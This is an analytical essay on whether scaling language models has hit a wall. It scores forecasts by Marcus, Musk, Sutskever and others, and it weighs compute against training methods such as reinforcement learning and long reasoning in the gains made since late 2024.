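The cost of first reaching a level of ability is also a poor guide to its later cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance from language models has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Altman's figure of tenfold is at the top of that range. The price fell almost 32-fold a year for the highest levels of performance but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, which is close to estimates of how fast AI models' energy efficiency improves. The trend was similar on hard science questions and competition mathematics, but the data from a test of software repair were too sparse to establish any progress.

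Costs at the frontier, by contrast, are rising. If each year the largest training runs use four times as much compute and chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective, the cost of those runs roughly triples annually. Over two years, the cost of a task would fall from a dollar to between one and four cents, while the cost of a frontier training run would rise from $100 million to nearly $1 billion.

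These trends suggest that early prices are a poor guide to what an architecture needs. Most leading models remained transformers while prices fell, so the early price of an ability greatly overstated what a transformer needed to provide it. However, part of the fall came from better chips and perhaps from thinner profit margins, which are unrelated to the network. Cheap models also often learn from the output of expensive ones, so somebody still has to pay for the expensive model first.

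Cheaper computing hasn't lowered total spending on it, because people use more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes a resource so much more useful that total consumption rises. Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Revenue grew even faster, so the bill fell from 201 percent of revenue to 55 percent, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. In the third quarter the share rose to nearly 60 percent, based on about $17 billion of revenue and the figure of almost $10 billion for compute in You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

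## How predictions of a scaling wall have fared

Shortages of text, power or money could stop progress. For years, critics have forecast a scaling wall, a point beyond which more resources bring little or no improvement. The most persistent is Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who held the 2023 dialogue with Booch. He wrote in *Deep Learning* in 2018 that the technique "may well be approaching a wall", much as he had anticipated in 2012. Meanwhile, enthusiasts have forecast that scale would soon produce machines as capable as people.

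If critics' forecasts of a scaling wall were usually right, that would lend some support to the ceiling reading, the view that language models cannot reach general intelligence at any scale. But few of the forecasts are precise enough to lend that support, even when they turn out to be right.

### How to score a forecast

The same four questions can apply to forecasts from both camps: what quantity the forecast was about, what date it gave, what then happened to that quantity, and whether the result is relevant to judging the architecture.

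Many of these forecasts have no date. A claim that progress is already stalling counts as wrong here if the quantity in question improved a lot in the next two years. That limit is arbitrary, but it is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. A claim that something will never happen stays open until it happens.

"Did the wall come?" also has more than two answers:

- The wall never came. More of the same resources, used in the same way, kept buying improvement.
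- The wall came for one method. More pre-training, for example, stopped helping much.
- Developers passed the wall by changing the method. Pre-training stopped helping much, but models kept improving because compute went into something else.

Two older technologies illustrate the difference. In the 2000s, chipmakers stopped raising the clock speed of processors because each increase cost too much and brought too little benefit. Computers kept getting faster because manufacturers put several processing cores on each chip. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, when airlines came to care more about fuel than speed, and no other method has since shortened the flight. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use both examples in *AI Scaling Myths*, a June 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They point out that nobody could have predicted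 either plateau from the trend line.

### The scorecard

Marcus made his best-known forecast in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. Two months later Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In 2024 Elon Musk forecast an AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus quotes both men as examples of misplaced faith in scale.

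The table also includes a much narrower forecast, OpenAI's estimate of the loss that GPT-4 would reach at the end of its training.

| Forecast | Quantity | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict | Bearing on architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022: scaling limits may already be near | Reasoning, common sense, truthfulness, toxicity | None | GPT-4 did better on all four a year later | Mostly wrong | Some, on truthfulness |
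| De Freitas, May 2022: "The Game is Over!" | General intelligence | None | No agreed case yet, and methods have changed | Open | Little |
| OpenAI: GPT-4's final loss | Loss | End of the training run | Very close match | Right | None |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one human | General ability | End of 2025 | It did not happen | Wrong | Little |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, June 2024: scaling alone will not reach AGI | General intelligence | None | No agreed case yet | Open | Little |
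| Press reports, November 2024: bigger models are disappointing | Gain over GPT-4 | The next releases | GPT-4.5 brought modest gains at a high price | Right about those models | Little |
| Sutskever, December 2024: pre-training as we know it will end | Use of pre-training | None | Developers still pre-train, but add other training | Open | None, since he blamed data |
| Marcus, February 2025: longer reasoning will probably not rescue language models | Reliability | None | Large gains on tests, but errors persist | Open | Some |
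| Marcus, mid-2025: "Scaling has run out" | General ability | Already true | Epoch AI's index rose faster than before | Wrong about ability as a whole | Little |
| Marcus, June 2026: computing race will hit a wall of cost | Spending | "Eventually" | Spending was still rising in late 2026 | Open | None |

Only two of the forecasts had a firm deadline and a quantity that a neutral observer could check, if we count "smarter than any one human" as checkable. One was right and the other was wrong.

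### What Marcus claimed in 2022

The title of Marcus's 2022 essay is much bolder than its text. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", and that the field was "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns, but he gave no date or number. He objected that predicting text is not the same as understanding it, and that scaling laws are observations that may not hold forever. He didn't claim that bigger networks would stop getting better at predicting text.

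He also did not want to abandon neural networks. He argued for hybrids that combine them with symbol manipulation, which uses explicit rules and variables as ordinary software does. Part of his evidence was a contest at the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

Marcus's closest statement to a testable forecast was that scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. GPT-4 came out a year later. In a later comment, one of his readers raised the obvious objection that GPT-4 was a significant advance on GPT-3.

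In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 95 percent on a test of common sense, compared with 86 percent for GPT-3.5, the improved successor to GPT-3. On school mathematics problems it scored 92 percent, up from 57, though OpenAI had included some problems of the same kind in its training data. It responded with toxic text to 0.7 percent of a set of provocative prompts, compared with 6.5 percent for GPT-3.5.

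On a test of truthfulness, which measures whether models repeat popular misconceptions, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 after pre-training. It improved much more when OpenAI trained it further on people's ratings of its answers. So on this measure Marcus was close to right about scale. Developers made progress by changing how they trained the network, while keeping the transformer architecture.

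Some of Marcus's evidence was also weaker than he could have known. He cited DeepMind's tests of Gopher, but later that month Hoffmann and colleagues showed that Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Part of what looked like a limit of scaling came from dividing the compute budget badly between parameters and training text. But the finding supports Marcus's more general warning, because it overturned advice based on Kaplan's scaling law.

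Marcus now describes his target more narrowly. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, and he defines his target the same way in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, written around December 2025. That claim does run through the essay, and nobody has refuted it. But the essay also claimed that limits might already have arrived, and its title made readers remember that claim instead.

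The claim that scaling alone cannot reach AGI has also become very hard to refute. Someone would have to reach AGI by enlarging the models of 2022 without changing anything else, and no leading developer is trying to do this.

### The disappointing models of late 2024

In November 2024, evidence for a wall came from inside the companies. NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes disappointing results at all three. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had missed the company's performance target. It did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training data, and insiders considered it a smaller step than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Google's next version of Gemini fell short of internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost.

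According to Futurism, The Information had reported that some OpenAI researchers saw no improvement at all in areas such as coding. Platformer's headline, *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, made a stronger claim than most of the evidence supported. Sam Altman replied, "There is no wall." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he saw no sign of levelling off, but that it could happen at any time.

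*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Orion was already about as good as GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training. By the end, its lead over GPT-4 was far smaller than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3. Insiders took this as a sign that scaling was failing, but the remaining three quarters of the run only multiplied Orion's compute by four, whereas GPT-4 had about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. DeepMind's published fit has a compute exponent of 0.154, which implies that four times the compute lowers the avoidable part of the loss by 19 percent and 70 times the compute lowers it by 48 percent.

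This comparison is rough, because a model partway through a training run differs from a smaller finished model. Still, the scaling law predicted a much smaller step. The insiders' reports are evidence that the returns were poor, which the law had already implied, but they are much weaker evidence that the law had stopped holding.

Nathan Lambert made a similar distinction at the time in *Scaling realities*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. He wrote that he had heard nothing inside the laboratories to suggest that scaling laws were stopping, though the curves had begun to bend slightly and developers were spending more to straighten them. Improvements noticeable to an average user had slowed. Loss could therefore keep falling as predicted while the product became harder to sell.

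Some explanations were practical. Two of Bloomberg's sources blamed a lack of coding data for some of Orion's weakness. The Reuters report *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) also cites hardware failures during long runs and power shortages. OpenAI had also tried pre-training Orion on synthetic data, but staff found that this made it too much like earlier models.

In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor called it premature to declare model scaling dead, because the apparent slowdown had so many possible causes. They had warned against scaling hype six months earlier, and thought the sudden change of mood was based on very little new information. Their caution has held up well, but their predictions about what came next have a more mixed record. They correctly expected rapid short-term gains from test-time compute, the compute a model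 uses while answering. They also expected these gains to be uneven and to depend more on new algorithms than on investment in hardware, but companies have since invested more in hardware than ever.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of bigger pre-training

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) calls it "a step forward in scaling up pre-training and post-training" and OpenAI's largest model for chat. The model did not reason at length before answering, so it was an unusually clean test of what a much larger pre-training run could achieve.

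GPT-4.5 got a cool reception. Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (2025) reported that it already lagged competitors' models, and TechTalks' *Was GPT-4.5 a failure?* (2025) called it underwhelming. Much of the complaint was about price. According to Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, so the new model was 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times as expensive for output.

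Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, was more generous about GPT-4.5. In a post reproduced in Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an "odd" model, question its price*, he wrote that "everything is a little bit better", in ways that are hard to point to. He saw no advance in tasks where reasoning matters most, such as mathematics and code. By his rule of thumb, each increase of 0.5 in the version number means about ten times the pre-training compute.

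*OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that GPT-4.5 scored 32.6 percent on SWE-Lancer Diamond, a test of paid programming jobs, compared with 23.3 percent for GPT-4o and 10.8 percent for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI's deep research, a reasoning system that can search the internet, scored about 48 percent. On this test, the bigger pre-training run helped, but less than using compute in a different way.

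Opinions in hindsight are harsher. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, an engineer's page of notes, calls the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws" because nobody cared about it. That confuses commercial success with loss, which is what scaling laws predict. If GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's compute, the published DeepMind fit predicts a 30 percent fall in the avoidable loss. Public reactions can't show whether OpenAI achieved that fall, but they do suggest that customers would not pay 15 to 30 times as much for it.

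Narayanan and Kapoor had forecast something close to this in *AI Scaling Myths*. They argued that building bigger models did not look like a wise business move, even if the models had new abilities, because cost already held back many applications. They also expected training compute to keep growing, since developers can train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to use. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, which fits their account, and the largest training budgets kept growing.

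The claim that "capability is no longer the barrier to adoption" was probably wrong. By 2026, Anthropic could not supply all the computing its customers wanted, and more capable coding models had created much of that demand.

None of this is strong evidence for or against the transformer, because nobody trained a rival architecture with GPT-4.5's budget. A rival might have done far better or hit the same obstacle.

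### What Sutskever said would end

Ilya Sutskever's remarks carried special weight because he had been a leading advocate of scaling at OpenAI before leaving to found a rival, Safe Superintelligence. He told Reuters in November 2024 that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. In December he said at NeurIPS, the field's main research conference, that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end."

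Sutskever based his prediction on training data running out. In his talk, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he says that computers keep improving but "we have but one internet", and calls data the fossil fuel of AI. He also said that existing data could still take AI further, according to a press report reposted by Low (2024). A different network trained on the same internet would face the same shortage unless it learned more from each page.

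It is hard to say what would prove him wrong. Developers still begin with pre-training, and since he spoke some have published details of runs on tens of trillions of tokens. But they now add much more training afterwards, so a sympathetic reader can say that pre-training "as we know it" has ended. Narayanan and colleagues also point to his changed incentives. He had to raise money for scale at OpenAI, but then moved to a start-up with much less capital, where he had to persuade investors that scale was no longer enough.

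### GPT-5

Shortly before GPT-5 was released in August 2025, Marcus declared in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* that "Scaling has run out", citing as part of his evidence that GPT-5 had still not appeared. When it did, it disappointed many people who had expected another leap like GPT-4. In The New York Times' *How to Rethink A.I.*, Marcus presented systems like GPT-5 as proof that tech leaders had put too much faith in scale. He called the language models behind them "souped-up statistical regurgitation machines" that would keep having trouble with truth and reasoning.

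GPT-5 was a poor test of scale, though. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so its modest improvement can't show that more training compute has stopped improving models.

GPT-5 was also a fairly large improvement over GPT-4. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-4 scored 125.8, OpenAI's o1 scored about 142 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150. GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was therefore about one and a half times o1's. The improvement looked smaller because companies had released several strong models in between, so users were comparing GPT-5 with something much better than GPT-4.

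### A test built to resist scaling

The ARC-AGI puzzles have provided both the strongest evidence for critics of scale and the strongest evidence against them. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. Because each puzzle has its own rule, a program can't succeed by remembering answers, and Chollet expected that training bigger models on more text would not be enough to solve them.

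Chollet's prediction held for five years on his ARC-AGI benchmark. GPT-3 scored zero and GPT-4o about 5 percent. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with 172 times as much compute spent on answering. Chollet said that nobody could have got this result by putting more compute into GPT-4. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 with more pre-training, scored only about 10 percent.

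On this test, pre-training hit the wall, and developers got past it by changing the method. This is a clearer example than any of the press reports because the scores on a single fixed test show both the wall and the way past it.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with puzzles that were much harder for reasoning models. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, scores rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 92.5 percent in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited language models' poor results on tests of this kind as a reason to think the models might not do much beyond their training data, but the higher scores make that reason much weaker.

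High scores on grid puzzles may still overstate a model's ability to learn something new. Developers can generate thousands of similar puzzles for training, and o3 had trained on some of the public puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, strengthened that doubt. It puts the player in small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the controls and the goal. People can solve every game, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 98 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI, scored less than half a percent on the third.

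That gap did not last long either. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September on the standard harness, the software that shows the game to a model and passes the model's moves back. ARC Prize uses this harness for every developer's model, so 62.7 percent is the score to compare with the earlier ones.

Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference from its score of 62.7 percent came from software around the network. That difference is architectural in Booch's broad sense, but in the narrow sense the architecture was identical, so neither score can show whether the network is the wrong one.

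### Whether progress as a whole slowed

One test can mislead, so Epoch AI's index is a better guide to general progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A newer calculation, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or nearly 16 points a year.

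Progress on these tests therefore sped up around the time of the reports of a scaling wall. Forecasts of a general stall in late 2024 or 2025 were wrong by the rule used here.

Models that don't reason at length gained only about 6 points a year, compared with 8 for the whole field when no leading model reasoned at length. Taken at face value, progress without long reasoning slowed by about a quarter but did not stop, which fits steadily diminishing returns better than a wall. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI has revised the index and developers have moved their best people and much of their compute to reasoning models.

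The index's benchmarks mostly consist of questions with answers that a program can check, so it largely misses the areas where Marcus expected test-time compute to help less. He had warned that it would work best in mathematics and coding because developers can verify answers there. A 15-point gain also has no fixed meaning outside the index, and a model that makes such a gain can still invent a legal case.

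Some people forecast this mixture fairly well. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Time in late 2024 that scaling alone might not be enough, because each tenfold increase requires different innovations, but that AI progress need not slow overall. *Scaling Laws and Likely Limits to AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that developers would get around limits on data and compute with methods such as step-by-step reasoning and synthetic data. These forecasts had no deadline either, and a prediction that somebody will find a way is hard to prove wrong, but they named methods that developers went on to use.

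### How the enthusiasts did

The enthusiasts' most successful forecast was very narrow. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used that curve to forecast the model's final loss, and the result matched closely. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

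Predicting a model's loss is very different from predicting its intelligence. Musk's forecast failed by any ordinary reading. In March 2026, three months after his deadline, the best model tested on ARC-AGI-3 scored 0.5% on games that people can solve. The failure is weak evidence about architecture, since a forecaster can be too optimistic about the date even if the design is sound.

De Freitas's forecast was as imprecise as Marcus's opposing one. He gave no date, and his "Game is Over!" sounds more extreme than the post as a whole. Marcus quoted his list of improvements only as far as "bigger, safer, compute efficient" and replaced the rest with "etc." The original also included better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data. Later progress fits the forecast well if all of these count as scale, but if scale means only more parameters, text and compute, developers have needed a good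 deal else.

Marcus's 2022 essay also contains two older forecasts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would read medical scans better than radiologists, and that hospitals should stop training new ones. Marcus wrote that by 2022 not one radiologist had lost a job to it. Hinton had forecast better readings, not lost jobs, but his advice about training was bad. In 2021 Sam Altman claimed that within a few years computers "that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice. Chatbots now do both, so most of that forecast came true, though nobody can determine whether they think.

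### Marcus since 2025

Marcus's position has shifted as methods have changed. In February 2025 he argued that pure scaling had failed. His main example was Grok 3, which xAI had trained with 15 times the compute of Grok 2. Grok 3 still made up facts, including an earthquake in Montana, and could not label the parts of a bicycle. He accepted that test-time compute would help for a while on some problems, but thought it "probably not enough to rescue" generative AI. He also expected a major market correction, "possibly soon".

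His claim about reliability has proved more accurate than his claim about progress. Models still state falsehoods with confidence, and no leading developer says it has solved this. But he took the errors as signs that the whole approach was nearing its limits, and models improved faster on general tests over the next year and a half. Technology shares did fall sharply in autumn 2026, but that was about 20 months after he wrote, later than most investors would call soon.

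At a software conference in 2026, Gary Marcus made a subtler case. He argues in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* that pure language models will not reach AGI without symbolic techniques, and that companies have quietly begun to adopt such techniques, as in Anthropic's Claude Code. A coding assistant does combine a neural network with ordinary programs that search files and run tests, so he has a point about the broad architecture. But if he can count both the successes of such combinations and the failures of plain language models in his favour, no result can count against him. To make this a testable forecast, he would have to say in advance which symbolic part a system needs and what the system can't do without that part.

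In June 2026 he told Fortune that the race for computing power would eventually hit a wall because of its enormous capital costs, and that the companies building data centres could end up like airlines, with heavy expenses and thin margins (Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). This newest forecast may well be right. Investors have already punished the four biggest spenders for their rising investment. But a company may be unable to pay for its data centres even if the network running in them works well, and a rival design that needed the same data centres would have the same building costs.

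## Whether scale or design produced the gains since late 2024

Language models have improved a lot since late 2024, and both sides of the argument over scale cite the improvement as evidence for their view. Supporters of scaling say developers found new ways to spend compute on the same transformer architecture. Critics say developers changed their methods because bigger models were no longer enough. The dispute is mainly about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, long written reasoning, and tools such as code execution.

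### Learning from marked answers

At first, developers used reinforcement learning on language models mostly to reward answers that people liked. According to Transformer, this got models to express what they already knew in a more agreeable way. The newer training uses tasks that a program can mark, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a piece of code that has to pass tests. In a typical version, one round goes like this:

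1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, say 16.
2. A program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each mark. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable.

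If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every adjusted mark is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only on problems the model already solves some of the time, which is one reason developers still pre-train first.

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published in November 2025, Sutskever says a weakness of this method is that a model gets a single score for all the steps leading to its answer, which may number in the hundreds of thousands. If a model makes a mistake in the third line of a proof and reasons perfectly afterwards, training discourages the good lines along with the bad one.

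### Longer reasoning and tools

Writing 30 times as much reasoning takes roughly 30 times as much compute, but the benefit can be large. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord finds that in the step from an ordinary model to an early reasoning model, reinforcement learning helped somewhat even with reasoning of the same length, but most of the gain came from the model's new ability to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long.

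Tools move some of the work out of the network. If someone asks how many prime numbers there are below a million, the model can write a five-line program for an ordinary computer to run. The software around the model then adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there.

| Change | Network | Training | Surrounding system | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Same | New goal and new tasks | Same when in use | More in training |
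| Long written reasoning | Same | Reinforcement learning makes it more useful | Same | More for each answer |
| Code execution and other tools | Same | Developers can include tools in the tasks | New | Depends on the task |

None of the three requires a new architecture in the narrow sense. In Booch's broad sense, the architecture has changed considerably.

### What sets the ceiling in reinforcement learning

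Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how much reinforcement learning improves a model as compute grows. Their experiments, most of them on a model with 8 billion parameters, took more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time. They trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems and held back another 1,000. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of the held-back problems, and the team recorded the share it got right. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

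R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the share of correct attempts after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the share that the curve approaches but never passes.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

With the team's best recipe, B was about 2 in one set of comparisons. At that value, a model reaches 80 percent of its eventual gain at twice C_mid, 90 percent at three times, and 99 percent at ten times. Beyond that, more compute adds almost nothing unless something else changes.

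Several changes raised A, the ceiling on performance. The chips that generated the attempts and the chips that adjusted the parameters ran different software, so they calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. Calculating the network's final layer more precisely reduced this mismatch and raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. A different formula for adjusting the parameters also raised A substantially. Using larger batches of problems and allowing longer reasoning slowed progress at first but led to higher final performance.

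A bigger network also raised the performance ceiling. The team applied its recipe to a version of Meta's Llama 4, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. This model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Scaling the original network and scaling reinforcement learning therefore seem to complement each other.

Other changes mostly affected efficiency. For example, some chips generated new attempts continuously while others adjusted the parameters, which reduced idle time and let the model approach nearly the same ceiling sooner. The division between changes that affected the ceiling and changes that affected efficiency wasn't exact. When the team combined the best settings and then undid them one at a time, most of the resulting ceilings were about the same. Three repeats of the full recipe gave an error margin of 0.02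 for the ceiling, A.

These results show that a plateau is not necessarily the limit of an architecture. Rounding error was part of the reason the curve leveled off at 0.52, but a researcher who saw the plateau might have concluded that the network could do no better.

The ceiling is also partly an assumption. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted its results almost perfectly with both the S-shaped curve and a plain logarithm, which has no ceiling until the score reaches 100 percent. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. The plateau usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most researchers can afford. Khatri and colleagues also tested their forecast over a fairly short range, using the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run to predict the next 50,000.

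### Ord's millionfold estimate

Toby Ord, who had earlier called the returns to pre-training poor, thinks the returns to reinforcement learning are much worse. His argument starts with OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model. The chart plots scores on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, against both training compute and test-time compute.

1. About 100 times as much test-time compute raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 percent.
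2. About 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from 33 to 66 percent. At that slope, going from 20 to 80 would take 10,000 times as much.
3. Epoch AI and an earlier study estimate that a model needs about 1,000 times as much test-time compute to match the gain from 100 times as much training compute, roughly the increase between one GPT generation and the next.
4. By the comparison in steps 1 and 2, reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as test-time compute. A gain the size of a GPT generation would therefore take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

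Ord finds some support in OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3. Scores on a version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning that began with o1.

The returns are poor partly because each attempt gives the model little to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 12,000 tokens and receive a single mark, which carries at most one bit of information, whereas a pre-training passage of the same length provides a correction at every token.

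At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute because they had done so little of it. If it takes 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.10 times that of pre-training. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times. Ord cites a chart from xAI suggesting that the two were equal for Grok 4 by July 2025. He calculates that using a million times Grok 4's training compute would require five years of the world's electricity production. In October 2025 he expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, after which developers would depend mainly on longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

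Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this. It agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer output, but adds that some tasks were previously impossible for models with any amount of test-time compute. It questions the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Better methods can also make the curve steeper, and OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was such a small part of its costs. In comparisons by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one, although these runs used much less compute than o1 or o3.

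Ord's result depends heavily on the slope. If the slope doubled, the climb from 20 to 80 percent would take 100 times the compute instead of 10,000 times, and the millionfold increase for a GPT generation would shrink to a thousandfold. His estimate is therefore best read as a description of OpenAI's early reasoning models rather than of reinforcement learning in general.

Epoch AI also argues that the high cost of long reasoning is temporary. To solve about 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, OpenAI's o4-mini generated 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, though in just eight months. This addresses Ord's worry about what users will pay for an existing ability, but his worry about new abilities remains, because the first model to reach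 a new level can still be very expensive.

Epoch AI's capability index has shown no slowdown since Ord wrote. That fits Epoch AI's more optimistic view, but it doesn't refute Ord, who allowed for another jump and expected longer reasoning to keep helping.

### Dividing the credit

GPT-5 is the clearest sign that compute for the final training run doesn't explain all the gains, because it probably used less than GPT-4.5 and did better on many tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. Reasoning training then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while later training stays at $2 million. Epoch AI warns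 that the tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies between tests.

OpenAI could have applied the new training to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not do so because it lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors.

GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would have increased compute more than fiftyfold over that period.

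These estimates allow a very rough division of the credit. Suppose that the best models of 2025 had three times GPT-4's training compute. If ordinary improvements in method kept cutting the compute needed to a third each year, as Epoch AI has estimated, they were equivalent to about 16 times more compute over two and a half years. Reasoning training added another factor of 10. On a logarithmic scale, compute then accounts for 18 percent of the combined gain, and method, including reasoning training, accounts for 82 percent.

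But reasoning models also use much more compute for each answer. If their whole tenfold gain is credited to that extra compute, the share for compute rises from 18 to 55 percent. The split therefore depends on whether long reasoning is counted as a method or as compute. The two are also linked, because some improvements in method save more compute at larger scales, and new methods come from experiments, which took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

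There is also evidence that bigger pre-training kept working. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, using eight of Meta's Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so they probably differed little in method. Assuming that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's compute, its scores were on or above that trend line. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of improvements in data and methods, which should have raised its scores above a line based on compute alone.

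A model can improve as much as the scaling trend predicts and still not be worth its cost. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Pre-training GPT-5 with another hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4 would have required about 10²⁷ operations.

For the strongest models of 2026, any split of the gains between scale and design is mostly guesswork. As of October, nobody seemed to have published a reliable estimate of the training compute behind GPT-6 Astra or its closed rivals. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning would soon be too large a part of the budget to keep growing so fast on its own. Sutskever told Patel that Google appeared to have found a way to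 get more out of pre-training for Gemini, but he was relying on what people said on Twitter.

### Another kind of scaling, or a concession

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei giving the scaling side's account. He says that every so often "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit." Developers mainly scaled pre-training from 2020 to 2023, and reinforcement learning became a new focus in 2024. On this account, the transformer still works and developers have simply found more ways to apply compute to it.

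Gary Marcus sees a concession, since he counts coding assistants that run ordinary programs as a form of the neurosymbolic AI he recommends.

If "pure scaling" means making the network and its training text bigger while changing nothing else, Marcus is right that developers have moved on from it. They had good reason to, since a better training method produced larger gains for the same money. But the new methods do not make the systems less dependent on scale. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning are ways of using more compute, and by Ord's figures they need a lot of it. The gains since late 2024 therefore offer little evidence that a change of method will remove the need for huge data centres.

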